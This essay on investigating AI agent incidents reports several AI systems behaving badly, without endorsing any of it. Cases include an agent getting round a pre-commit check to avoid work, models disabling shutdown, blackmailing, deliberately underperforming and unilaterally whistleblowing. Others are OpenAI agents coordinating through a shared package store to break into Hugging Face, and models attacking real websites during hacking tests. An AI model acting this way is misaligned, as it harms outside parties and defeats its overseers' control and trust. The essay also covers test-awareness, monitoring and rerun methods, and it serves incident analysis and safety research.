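Suppose the agent deletes the invoices in 13 of 100 unchanged reruns, and in 3 of 100 with the missing line restored. (These numbers are invented.) The difference is 10 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance, is:

√(0.13 × 0.87 / 100 + 0.03 × 0.97 / 100) ≈ 0.038

The 95 percent interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

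0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.038, or roughly 3 to 17 percentage points

The line very probably matters, but the firm can't tell whether it prevents 3 deletions in every 100 runs or 17. Smaller experiments are much less informative. If one version made 3 deletions in 20 reruns and the other made 1 in 20, the difference would again be 10 points, but the interval would run from about −8 to 28. The firm would need about 110 reruns of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real drop from 13 to 3 percent.

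Testing many edits also raises the risk of a false positive. If the firm tests 20 edits that have no effect, about one will still appear to matter at this level of confidence. The firm should therefore choose its main comparisons in advance and check any surprising result with fresh reruns.

The two rates also say something about the original deletion. If restoring the line never causes a deletion that wouldn't otherwise have happened, the share of deletions that depend on its absence is:

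(0.13 − 0.03) / 0.13 ≈ 77 percent

So the missing line was probably necessary for the original deletion, although the estimate is rough because the rates are uncertain. No number of reruns can show whether this particular deletion was among the 77 percent. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites earlier work that treats the randomness of model decisions as a fundamental limit on reconstruction. That limit applies to reconstructing a single run, but randomness is much less of an obstacle to measuring what makes an action more likely.

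The interval also applies only to the situation the firm restored. Rerunning that situation a thousand more times would make the estimate more precise but would not show what the agent does on other servers.

### Kimi and the blocked commit

One of the paper's case studies tests whether Kimi K2 Thinking was avoiding work. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the model in November 2025. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, found it to be the most capable Chinese model at the time.

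The researchers asked the agent to improve type checking in a software library. Type checking looks for places where code may handle the wrong kind of data. The agent had to set up a check that would run before every commit, which is a saved change to the project, and then commit a small marker file. The library already contained many errors, so the new check blocked the commit. The agent could either fix all the errors or violate its instructions by getting round the check.

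It got round the check in 13 percent of runs. Its reasoning often included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", and sometimes claimed that its own approach was more proper than the user's. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes three tests of possible explanations:

| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model didn't want to do the work | With fewer errors to fix, it uses the workaround less often | The rate fell smoothly as the number of errors fell |
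| The model wrongly thought it should leave the errors alone | Asked about the situation in the third person, it sometimes says not to fix them | It never said this |
| The model knew the user would object and wanted to hide the workaround | Offered a choice of review, it picks the narrow one that would miss the workaround more often than in honest runs | It didn't |

The smooth fall is good evidence because most other explanations don't predict it. However, it doesn't completely distinguish unwillingness from doubt, since a model unsure it could fix hundreds of errors might also give up more often as the number grew.

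The test for covering up is much weaker. The model may have recognised that it was being tested, failed to understand what the narrow review would miss, or been willing to take a shortcut but unwilling to hide it. Only about 13 of every 100 runs contained a workaround, so the researchers needed many runs to get a reasonable number to compare.

A null result is only as informative as the test's ability to catch the behaviour. Suppose investigators initially put the chance that the model knew the user would object at 30 percent, and believe that this test would expose such a model 40 percent of the time and never accuse an innocent one. After the null result, the chance is still about 20 percent:

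(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70) ≈ 0.20

If the test exposed such models 95 percent of the time, the same result would reduce the chance to about 2 percent. To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers could try the test on a model they know is hiding something.

The researchers concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, but warned that they could easily be wrong. That seems right. The model's answers in the third person suggest that it could work out what the user wanted, so this was probably not a simple misunderstanding. It is less clear whether the model made that inference while taking the shortcut, or had persuaded itself that the user would accept the shortcut.

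### Several motives at once

The Kimi study had one obvious quantity to vary, the number of errors. When behaviour has several causes, changing them one at a time can be misleading. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson asked a later model, Kimi K2.5, to improve a company's email to investors. The company's files showed that its main client was using its product to surveil an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65 percent of runs, the model blew the whistle, for example by adding a warning to the email.

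When the researchers replaced the revealing file with mundane content, the rate fell to zero. Removing only the ethical content reduced it to 35 percent, an effect about three times as large as that of any other single change. Reducing it to about 3 percent took several changes together. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect by itself, but it lowered the rate after the researchers had removed several other motives. An investigator who tested each feature separately would have wrongly concluded that the country didn't matter.

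They also changed who would receive the email. The disclosure rate was 88 percent for the company's board, 29 percent for a reporter, 23 percent for a regulator and 11 percent for landlords. Aditya and Gerson take this as evidence that the recipient's financial stake matters, because a model driven only by ethics would have disclosed the problem more evenly. But boards and reporters differ in other ways too, and the model may have treated telling the board as a normal part of its job. Repeating the test with a board that has no money at stake would help separate these explanations.

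### What investigators can't restore

When an incident involved a live website or a stranger's mailbox, investigators can have a language model invent the missing tool results, as Anthropic did, or build a simulator with fixed rules, as in the mailbox study. Fixed rules make the experiment easier to repeat, but they can't cover actions nobody anticipated.

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports an experiment on web agents in which researchers removed the option that an agent had chosen. The rest of the run departed from the original within one step. After that, the investigator is comparing two different situations rather than the same situation with one feature changed.

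Restarting partway through a run causes a different problem, because the agent continues from a transcript that already contains its own misconduct. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it read, in 55 percent when one of its own turns followed the reminder, and in 40 percent when three did. Reruns from late in a transcript therefore partly measure the agent's tendency to continue what it was already doing. They can show what would have stopped the agent at that point, but they are poor evidence of why the misconduct began.

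Sometimes the model is no longer available to rerun. The one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, for example, has been deactivated. Reruns of GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered the remaining agents, might suggest explanations, but those explanations wouldn't necessarily apply to the deactivated model. Anthropic has recreated parts of the attack to test its own models. These tests can show whether Claude would do something similar, but not why OpenAI's agents did it.

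Models that recognise a test are probably a more lasting problem. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. The experiment therefore can't show whether they would stop on the real internet or make the same mistake as Mythos 5.

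Recognising a test can make a model behave better or worse. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a newsletter that summarises research papers, Google's Gemini models sometimes misbehave more when they suspect a test because they reason that simulated actions don't matter. The newsletter also describes an Anthropic experiment that suppressed internal activity associated with recognising tests. Blackmail then appeared in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. This suggests that recognising the test had made blackmail less likely, although suppressing that activity may have had other effects too.

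Researchers can check whether a model behaves differently in runs where it mentions a test. Aditya and Gerson found almost no difference for Kimi K2.5, but this check misses any suspicion the model didn't write down. The effect of suspecting a test may also vary between versions of a model. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that the newer Kimi K2.6 recognised a test and adjusted its responses in 60 percent of cases, according to the company Neo Research.

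Simulations seem less likely to look like tests when they start from real material. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes how OpenAI took about 1.3 million real conversations and replaced the old model's replies with a new model's. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of this simulated traffic as looking like a test, compared with 5.4 percent of real traffic. The method also worked fairly well for agents when the tool simulator had access to the original code. This is encouraging for incident investigators, who normally have a real transcript.

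Rerunning the situation helps much less with behaviour that arises among many agents. A hundred full reruns of the Hugging Face case would need about 120,000 agents, and each rerun would still count as only one observation. Investigators could instead rerun a single agent with the contents of the message board fixed. For example, they might delete the message urging KAM1196A to keep its promise and see whether the agent still went ahead. That would show how an agent responds to pressure from its peers, but not how that pressure arose in the group.

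### Does rewording the problem away show that it was harmless?

Two studies reversed the apparent meaning of alarming results by changing the instructions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* summarises both.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda studied models that disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems, despite instructions to allow shutdown. They found that this behaviour, which looked like self-preservation, came from ambiguity about whether to finish the problems or comply with the shutdown. When the instructions made clear that shutdown had priority, the models no longer resisted.

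Hopman and colleagues studied models that blackmailed people who threatened to delete them. The prompt told the model to analyse how its situation affected its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When the researchers removed this instruction, the blackmail rate for Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86 to 18 percent. Macar and colleagues separately found that sentences of self-preservation reasoning had a negligible effect on how often models blackmailed someone.

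The shutdown result is the more reassuring of the two, because a model with a strong drive to survive would have had a reason to resist the clearer instruction as well. In the blackmail test, one sentence had a very large effect, but it didn't ask for blackmail, and a rate of 18 percent without it is still alarming. Opus 4.1 is an older model, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

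A clearer instruction can also stop a model that was misbehaving knowingly. In another case from the post, Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would help a second model solve maths problems in general. It often copied the answers to the practice problems into the prompt instead. When the software made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped. The researchers concluded that the original behaviour was poor judgement. But a model that cheats when it thinks nobody minds would probably stop too, because it could tell from the question that somebody does mind.

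A similar dispute concerns OpenAI's o3, which deliberately underperformed on a test. After rewording the instructions, Aditya and Gerson attributed this almost entirely to confusion about what the user wanted. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Why did my model do that?* strongly disagreed, and pointed to a more detailed study that had also varied the consequences of the model's actions. Varying the consequences separates the explanations better. If the model is only confused, changing what happens to it after a high score should make little difference as long as the instructions stay equally unclear, but if it is underperforming to avoid those consequences, it should do so at a different rate.

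Behaviour that is entirely explained by confusion can still do harm. In a Google DeepMind study summarised by *AI Safety at the Frontier*, clarifying the constraints brought sabotage by Gemini models close to zero, but people outside a laboratory often give unclear instructions. The firm could reword its request so that the agent leaves the invoices alone, but the next employee with a full disk would probably word it differently.

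## Tracing causes in training, set-up and management

Even if the firm's reruns show that the agent deleted the invoices because it took "old" to mean "disposable", the firm still has to find out why the agent could delete anything on the server, why there was no other copy, and why the model read "old" that way. The answers depend on decisions by the people who set up the server, ran the firm and trained the model.

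### CAST and the trouble with root causes

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), a method for investigating accidents. Its underlying theory, described in *STPA Handbook*, assumes that accidents can result from unsafe interactions between components even when none of them has failed.

CAST therefore rejects the search for a single root cause. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* call this habit "root cause seduction". Naming one cause gives an illusion of control. Investigators usually pick an operator's error or a technical fault and ignore management, so the organisation fixes a symptom and has the same accident again.

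An investigator using CAST works through five steps:

1. Define the loss and the safety constraint, the rule that should have prevented it. List the events without assigning blame, and write down the questions they raise.
2. Map the controllers, meaning every person, team or device with the job of enforcing the constraint. Note what each could do and what feedback it received.
3. For each controller, work out what it did, what it knew, and why that seemed reasonable at the time.
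4. Look for problems that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication, commercial pressure or gradual change.
5. Recommend changes, give each one an owner, and check later whether it worked.

The third step takes the most effort. "The responder ignored the alert" is only a partial explanation, because the next responder may have the same information and do the same thing.

### The conditions behind the Hugging Face attack

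In the Hugging Face case, the loss was a break-in at another company, and the constraint was that agents under test must not reach outside systems. OpenAI relied on sandboxes, network rules, a package store, automated alerts and human responders to enforce this constraint.

The package store shows how parts can work as designed and still be unsafe together. OpenAI set it up so that agents could install software without contacting the public internet, and gave them all the same login. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file used the store to leave a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Others found such notes and replied. According to OpenAI, they built this early message board with the login they had been given, without exploiting any flaw. (They did exploit flaws later, to reach the internet and take control of the store.)

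Many agents also had tasks they couldn't complete. The creators of ExploitGym, the hacking test, estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks are impossible as set. OpenAI found that no model had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent. The figures needn't agree, since a model may have passed an impossible task by cheating, and a possible task may simply be too hard so far. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 percent were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to come up there than one of the other 700:

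(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47 times as likely

Longer runs probably explain some of this difference, because an agent that can't finish keeps working. OpenAI gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its customers get, and agents with larger budgets joined the board more often. Since OpenAI set the budgets, this is fairly good evidence that long runs mattered apart from whether an agent could finish.

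The number of runs mattered too. If only one agent in 10,000 would think of starting a message board (an invented rate), the chance that at least one of 20,000 agents does so is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 percent. Once one agent has started the board, the others only have to find it.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice all this:

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | Response |
|---|---|---|
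| Around 26 May | An agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | None that OpenAI reports |
| 27 June | A scan of the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the store as a message board | They advised that the run could continue |
| 5 July, after an outage late on 4 July | Signs that someone had gained administrator control of the store | They took it offline, withdrew the shared login and blocked the known flaws |
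| 7 July | A rebuilt store with those fixes in place | Cyber evaluations resumed |

By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and were leaving messages in folder names. The repairs had closed specific routes, but the agents still shared storage, and many still had impossible tasks and a lot of time.

The responders on 27 June knew about the message board, but OpenAI writes that on 5 and 6 July the leaders in charge of incident response were not aware of the board or its significance. This looks like a failure of communication between teams, and investigators would miss it if they blamed the responder who let the run continue.

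Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI says only that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight". Hindsight bias could easily distort judgments of the responders, because a hacking test produces suspicious traffic by design and the scan may have looked normal. But OpenAI doesn't explain why the responders thought the run could continue, and a CAST investigator would want to interview them. Criticism of the restart is harder to attribute to hindsight, because by then staff had evidence that the store had been completely taken over.

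### What only OpenAI could check

Greenblatt and his colleagues, who are outside OpenAI, confirmed that the impossible tasks and the shared store contributed. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The earlier training incidents and the planned remedies were outside their scope, and they didn't check OpenAI's report. The evidence on the warnings, the training history and the remedies therefore comes mainly from OpenAI. Its outside advisers helped to validate "key findings", but the report doesn't specify which ones.

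OpenAI's remedies cover containment, monitoring, alignment training and incident response. It now requires high-risk code to run in stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network control. It is extending chain-of-thought monitoring to training and evaluations, with round-the-clock alerts for the most severe cases. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive.

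This rule would have helped on 27 June only if staff had interpreted it strictly. The alert that day was correct, and the responders found its source. They could have reached the same decision under the new rule by treating "it's only the hacking test" as a false positive.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI developed the monitoring knowing what had happened. In another preliminary experiment, the instructions and scaffold that OpenAI uses in its products cut attempts to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Outsiders can't yet verify either claim, but if the experimental result holds up, the same model behaves very differently depending on its set-up.

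OpenAI names impossible tasks as a significant factor, but its plan includes no check that evaluation tasks are solvable. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm this before they start.

### One supplier, several developers

The immediate cause was different in the break-ins by Anthropic's models, where nobody had closed the internet connection in the first place. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all compromised outside organisations during tests supplied by Irregular. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* notes that Irregular also lists Google as a customer.

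Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on one scenario, in which the model plays a malicious employee trying to reach his company's database. The name Irregular invented for the company matched a real website, and Irregular left internet access on. The model's instructions included the target's internal addresses, and in the vast majority of runs it stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful, models attacked the real site. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

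The company attributes the matching name to human oversight. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who found three incompatible explanations in Irregular's post: a failed check, a website too obscure to find, and a website that might have appeared later. The right remedy depends on which explanation is true. Irregular plans to recheck names before each run, which would catch new websites. But it also writes that its initial review failed to identify the connection, which suggests that the site already existed. In that case, repeating the check that missed it may not help much.

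Woodward also objects to Irregular's claim that the cases were "not materially separate incidents". A shared cause doesn't make several break-ins one event, and the models behaved differently. Anthropic's internal research model stopped when it recognised a real company, while Opus 4.7 carried on. Both cases involved the faulty connection, so it can't by itself explain that difference. The models were working on different scenarios, though, so this isn't a controlled comparison. A better comparison would count how often each developer's models left the simulation in the same scenario. Irregular may have the logs to do this, but it hasn't published the counts.

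Irregular argues that the incident reveals nothing notable about any model, because the real site was so poorly protected that most frontier models could have broken in. The weak protection explains why the models were able to break in, but not why a few runs attacked the site when nearly all the others left it alone. Anthropic reports that in its four runs, Claude first had trouble reaching the simulated target, so a fault in the test may also have contributed.

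### How to show that training caused it

An investigator who suspects that training caused a behaviour can begin by searching the transcripts of training runs for earlier instances and checking whether the model was rewarded for them. OpenAI has done this and found, for example, an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page had no setting for this. It gained full control of the machine, used that control to change the time and was also rewarded.

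OpenAI reports that this kind of probing became more common during one training run for the model that led the attack. Agents sent each other unauthorised messages about as often as before, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI suspects that the messaging habit carried over from legitimate training in teamwork.

These findings make training a likely contributor, but a rise during training could have other causes. The model was also becoming more capable, and later tasks may have had more broken tools. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model, with different later training, found material left behind in the store and used it to regain administrator control. Either the two models had learned similar habits or the situation would have led many models to act this way, and we can't tell which from the search.

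Searching training transcripts costs less than retraining, but it is still expensive. Greenblatt and his colleagues spent roughly $300 in computing credits per transcript, and at that rate a million transcripts would cost about $300 million. Most training transcripts are probably much shorter than theirs, but a developer searching millions of them still has to read each one less thoroughly.

Anthropic ran a similar search for the biased reasoning seen in its own incidents and got a different result. It found examples in training transcripts, but they didn't become more frequent as training went on, which suggests that this stage of training wasn't directly rewarding such reasoning. The bias could still have come from an earlier stage.

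Comparing checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, can narrow the search. If investigators give every checkpoint the same test and the behaviour jumps between two of them, the data used in between are the most likely cause. Because the test stays fixed, a change in the training tasks can't produce the jump. The amount of testing needed depends on how rare the behaviour is and how long it takes to appear. At 110 runs per checkpoint, about the number needed to detect a drop from 13 to 3 percent, 20 checkpoints would need 2,200 runs. Anthropic's incidents took 10 to 34 hours of work each, so 2,200 runs of that length would take between 22,000 and 75,000 hours in total.

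OpenAI's report contains no such test, although the company still keeps checkpoints from the model's family in restricted storage. Anthropic's evidence that biased reasoning has declined comes from comparing finished models, which differ in far more than one batch of data.

The most direct test is to retrain the model without the suspect data. The Decoder reports that METR would like to see such ablation tests in the most thorough investigations. Investigators have to repeat part of the training both with and without the suspect data, preferably several times because training involves chance. No published investigation of these incidents seems to have done this.

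Anthropic has done something close to the reverse. It took 80 training environments that were vulnerable to cheating and deliberately trained a model on them. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training did not misbehave to the same degree, so the experiment is good evidence that rewarded cheating can produce such conduct. It doesn't show that it did so in the real incidents, because a training mix made entirely of flawed environments is a much stronger dose than a normal one. (When Anthropic reviewed its normal mix in the spring, it flagged just over 10 percent.)

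Anthropic accidentally came closer to an ablation during a real training run. In February, it noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. Measurements from both branches could have made this an experiment with little extra effort.

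Anthropic also found that adding alignment training reduces biased reasoning, but a remedy can work without removing the original cause. The same caution applies to a claim about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. In Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company attributes Claude's blackmail in earlier tests to internet text that portrays AI as evil. To test that directly, Anthropic would have to repeat pretraining without such text, which would cost far more than repeating three days of a later stage.

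### Does "misconfiguration" explain an incident or excuse the model?

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". This view is reasonable, because Anthropic had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access and had placed no limits on where they could look for the flag. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still supported this view after the September assessment, on the grounds that the environment had accidentally misled the model.

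But it is disputed whether the model believed this, and Anthropic no longer accepts the models' statements as proof that they did. Anthropic still thinks proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but adds that Claude should behave well when other safeguards fail. These views are consistent, because the open connection made the break-in possible and the models' conduct brought it about. The incident probably would not have happened if either had been missing.

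AISI's tests help separate the two, because AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose. Its set-up had other faults, but an accidental connection can't be why Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's project in those tests.

OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as the product of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The combination may have been rare, but agents had been meeting impossible tasks, probing the store and writing to one another since May, and staff had noticed some of this.

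The choice of explanation also affects who looks responsible. Irregular does if the cause is called "misconfiguration", and the company that trained the model does if it is called "misalignment". A developer controls its model's training, so it can't escape responsibility by blaming the model. But it can share much of the blame with a supplier if the cause is the supplier's network settings. This is a reason to have someone other than the developer or the supplier determine the cause.

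## Who investigates, and with what access

After the invoices disappeared, the firm could search its own server, but only the model's developer could search the training data. Each would be tempted to stop looking once the evidence pointed to the other. Larger incidents have the same problem, so the outcome of an investigation depends a good deal on who conducts it and what they are allowed to see and publish.

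### What each party can see

| Party | What it can see | Why it might hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, model versions, its own test runs, usually the chain of thought | Lawsuits, trade secrets, investors |
| Deploying company | Its prompts, scaffold, permissions and tool results | The fault may lie in its own set-up |
| Victim | Its server logs and its losses | The logs may reveal poor security |
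| Invited outsider | Whatever the host supplies | It wants to be invited again |
| Public authority | Whatever the law lets it demand | It may be protecting a prosecution, or itself |

One organisation can fill several of these roles. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was both the developer and the company running the agents, so it held nearly all the evidence about their reasoning. AISI, a public body, investigated an incident that its own test had caused.

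The developer usually has the best evidence, but its first account may be wrong in its own favour. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, an AI newsletter post, the critic Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic had written to Congress that its break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic later walked this back. The company may well have believed its explanation at the time, but a legislator with no other source couldn't have known how much it relied on what the models had said about themselves.

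Victims have less reason to protect the developer. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. Prosecutors in the United States have wide discretion over whether to investigate, so the lawyer Ilia Kolochenko goes too far when he argues, in SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, that they must start an investigation once a victim files a criminal complaint. A criminal investigation could force a company to hand over records that no victim can obtain. But investigators would mainly look at whether somebody broke the law, and the company's lawyers would have a reason to tell staff to say as little as possible. A victim that never noticed the attack, as in at least two of Anthropic's cases, also can't prompt an investigation.

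### The terms at OpenAI

On 29 July 2026, METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about the attack:

- which models took part, and whether OpenAI used them internally or only for testing
- what prompts and instructions the agents received
- what the key actions were, and in what order
- how the agents reasoned, and how their reasoning changed
- whether they took active steps to conceal their actions
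- whether separate instances of the models collaborated, and how
- whether the nature of the hacking test contributed to the misbehaviour

The first six questions resemble ones that METR had published the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was fair because so many of the test's tasks were impossible. But the agreement left out the obvious related question of how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators could therefore report that the test had contributed to the behaviour, but not whether the test or the training mattered more.

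The agreement also excluded the questions of whether the attack belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how to fix the behaviour. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's own investigation and planned repairs. The period formally ran from 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the data came from 7 July or later.

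One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to work with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they took requests on the message board as instructions. Greenblatt and his colleagues reported the remark, but the exclusions left them without a mandate to follow it up. OpenAI has since said something similar, and nobody outside the company has checked it.

The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems. They asked for data, and OpenAI decided what to supply. On 3 August they proposed a broader set of records, which would have made them more confident that they had seen all the relevant activity. They also offered to go ahead without them, as long as they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose that option and said the full set would take much more time to assemble.

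OpenAI became more forthcoming after the investigators warned in their next draft that most of the attack was probably missing from their transcripts. On 13 August they sent a new proposal, and OpenAI agreed to most of it a day later. OpenAI may have filled the gaps because the investigators had the right to publish them, and it would not have helped the company's reputation if they had reported missing most of the attack. The investigators said OpenAI's staff were also helpful throughout. Nine researchers spoke to them in some depth.

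### Redactions and future access

The two sides agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of the work. Beyond that, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators worked with OpenAI on wording to describe what it removed. They also put a statement at the top of the report saying whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description. The statement says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it.

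Other investigators should copy this device, because it lets a reader tell a report missing a few trade secrets from one missing its main finding. It still depends on the investigators' judgement of what was important. For example, OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. It also allowed only thirty verbatim snippets of reasoning, which excluded most of the more than 100 in the investigators' private report.

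OpenAI's comments also went beyond secrets, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Such feedback can correct mistakes, but readers of the final version can't tell whether a given change corrected an error or softened an accurate statement.

METR and Redwood took no fee, though they accepted about $400,000 of free credits for using OpenAI's models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and refuses payment for its assessments, but accepts access and tokens from the companies it works with. The access probably matters more than the credits, because METR could have paid for the credits itself but can't buy OpenAI's transcripts anywhere. In August, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

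The investigators write in a footnote that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with companies. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They say this affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

The admission doesn't discredit the report, which contains many findings unfavorable to OpenAI. Those findings are the most trustworthy part, because the pressure was to favor the company. Readers should be more careful where the report praises OpenAI or leaves out a criticism. The statement that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" may be sincere, but an investigator who hoped to be invited back would also have reason to write it.

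### Compulsory powers or an invitation

Critics of these terms want something closer to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates aviation accidents. The NTSB can investigate without an airline's permission, demand records and testimony, pursue questions the airline would prefer to avoid, and decide what to publish. The critics say that a company that sets the questions, selects the data and edits the report shouldn't call the result independent. They also say that OpenAI can put pressure on investigators without threatening them, because the investigators know it can choose not to invite them next time.

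The main arguments for voluntary access are that outsiders can start quickly and draw on the company's knowledge. The outside team reached its agreement with OpenAI nine days after the company realised what its agents had done, and published its report four weeks later. OpenAI was still investigating at the time, so the team could ask for experiments and records while staff were already working on them. No public agency had a team ready to analyse 1,300 very long transcripts. A company that invites investigators in can also volunteer information that they wouldn't know to subpoena.

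Compulsory powers might also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its break-ins because it decided to search its old test runs, and companies might search less if every discovery led to a public inquiry. The law would have to require the search too, or at least make being caught not looking worse for a company than facing an inquiry.

The two approaches can work together. The NTSB relies on manufacturers and airlines for technical help and lets them take part in its investigations, but it writes the conclusions itself. US law keeps its conclusions about the cause of an accident out of damages suits, so companies risk less by cooperating. An agency for AI incidents could leave minor cases to voluntary arrangements and take over when an agent has broken into someone else's systems.

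On the evidence so far, voluntary access worked well for establishing what the agents did but failed to establish what caused it, because OpenAI never let investigators examine the cause. This is the critics' hardest point to answer. Better-funded or braver investigators would have faced the same restriction.

OpenAI did not cut off METR's and Redwood's access after the August report. On 22 October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents and had found a number of new vulnerabilities. This is some evidence that investigators can criticize a company and keep their access, but the August report was fairly friendly, so it doesn't show what would happen after a hostile one.

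### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 9 September, looks considerably broader. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that the agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended by mutual consent. It covers all four break-ins. METR can read transcripts from outside the periods when the break-ins happened, and it can talk to employees, whom Anthropic permits to share confidential information.

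Each of these terms addresses a weakness of the work at OpenAI. Eight weeks should be enough to read more of the evidence by hand. Transcripts from other periods could show whether the break-ins were part of a pattern. Employees who are allowed to share confidential information can answer follow-up questions without first asking a lawyer, but that permission doesn't by itself let METR publish what they say.

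In July, METR listed the access it said an independent investigation would need. The table compares The Decoder's summary of that list with what the two companies granted.

| Access METR wants | OpenAI, July and August | Anthropic, terms reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Not the main model. GPT-5.6 Sol was available for analysis | Not mentioned |
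| Complete transcripts or environments, to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts from agreed dates, supplied on request | Broad, including transcripts from other periods |
| Interview staff | Yes, nine researchers in some depth | Yes, and staff may share confidential information |
| Search training data with classifiers | No, causes in training were out of scope | Not mentioned |
| Retrain without suspect data, for the most thorough investigations | No, for the same reason | Not mentioned |

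Anthropic may still have granted the kinds of access listed as "not mentioned", since the full agreement may cover them and "broad access" could include them. Anthropic has questioned and rerun its own models since the incidents, so it could let METR do the same with little extra work. Access to OpenAI's main model would be harder to arrange, because the company says that even its own researchers can't use it. But OpenAI says it encrypted the model and does not mention deleting it, so a later investigator could still ask to run it.

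Eight weeks from 9 September would have ended in early November. As of 23 November, METR's index of its posts listed no report from the investigation. The companies may have extended the work or may still be discussing redactions.

### Two reviews on different terms

METR published two other reviews of Anthropic that autumn, which are easy to confuse with the incident investigation. Both cover sections of Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the November review is separate from METR's work on the hacking incidents.

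The review of 20 October covers misalignment in high-stakes settings. According to Zvi's summary, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low. This suggests that an invited reviewer can publicly criticize its host's argument, at least when they agree on the conclusion.

The review of 5 November examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic's test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and internal surveys, and it conducted about 15 interviews. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld relevant information in a small number of cases.

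Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes METR's only protection, which was the right to say what level of access it had received, that the company had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR's findings did depend on that material. Infobae reports that METR admitted the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

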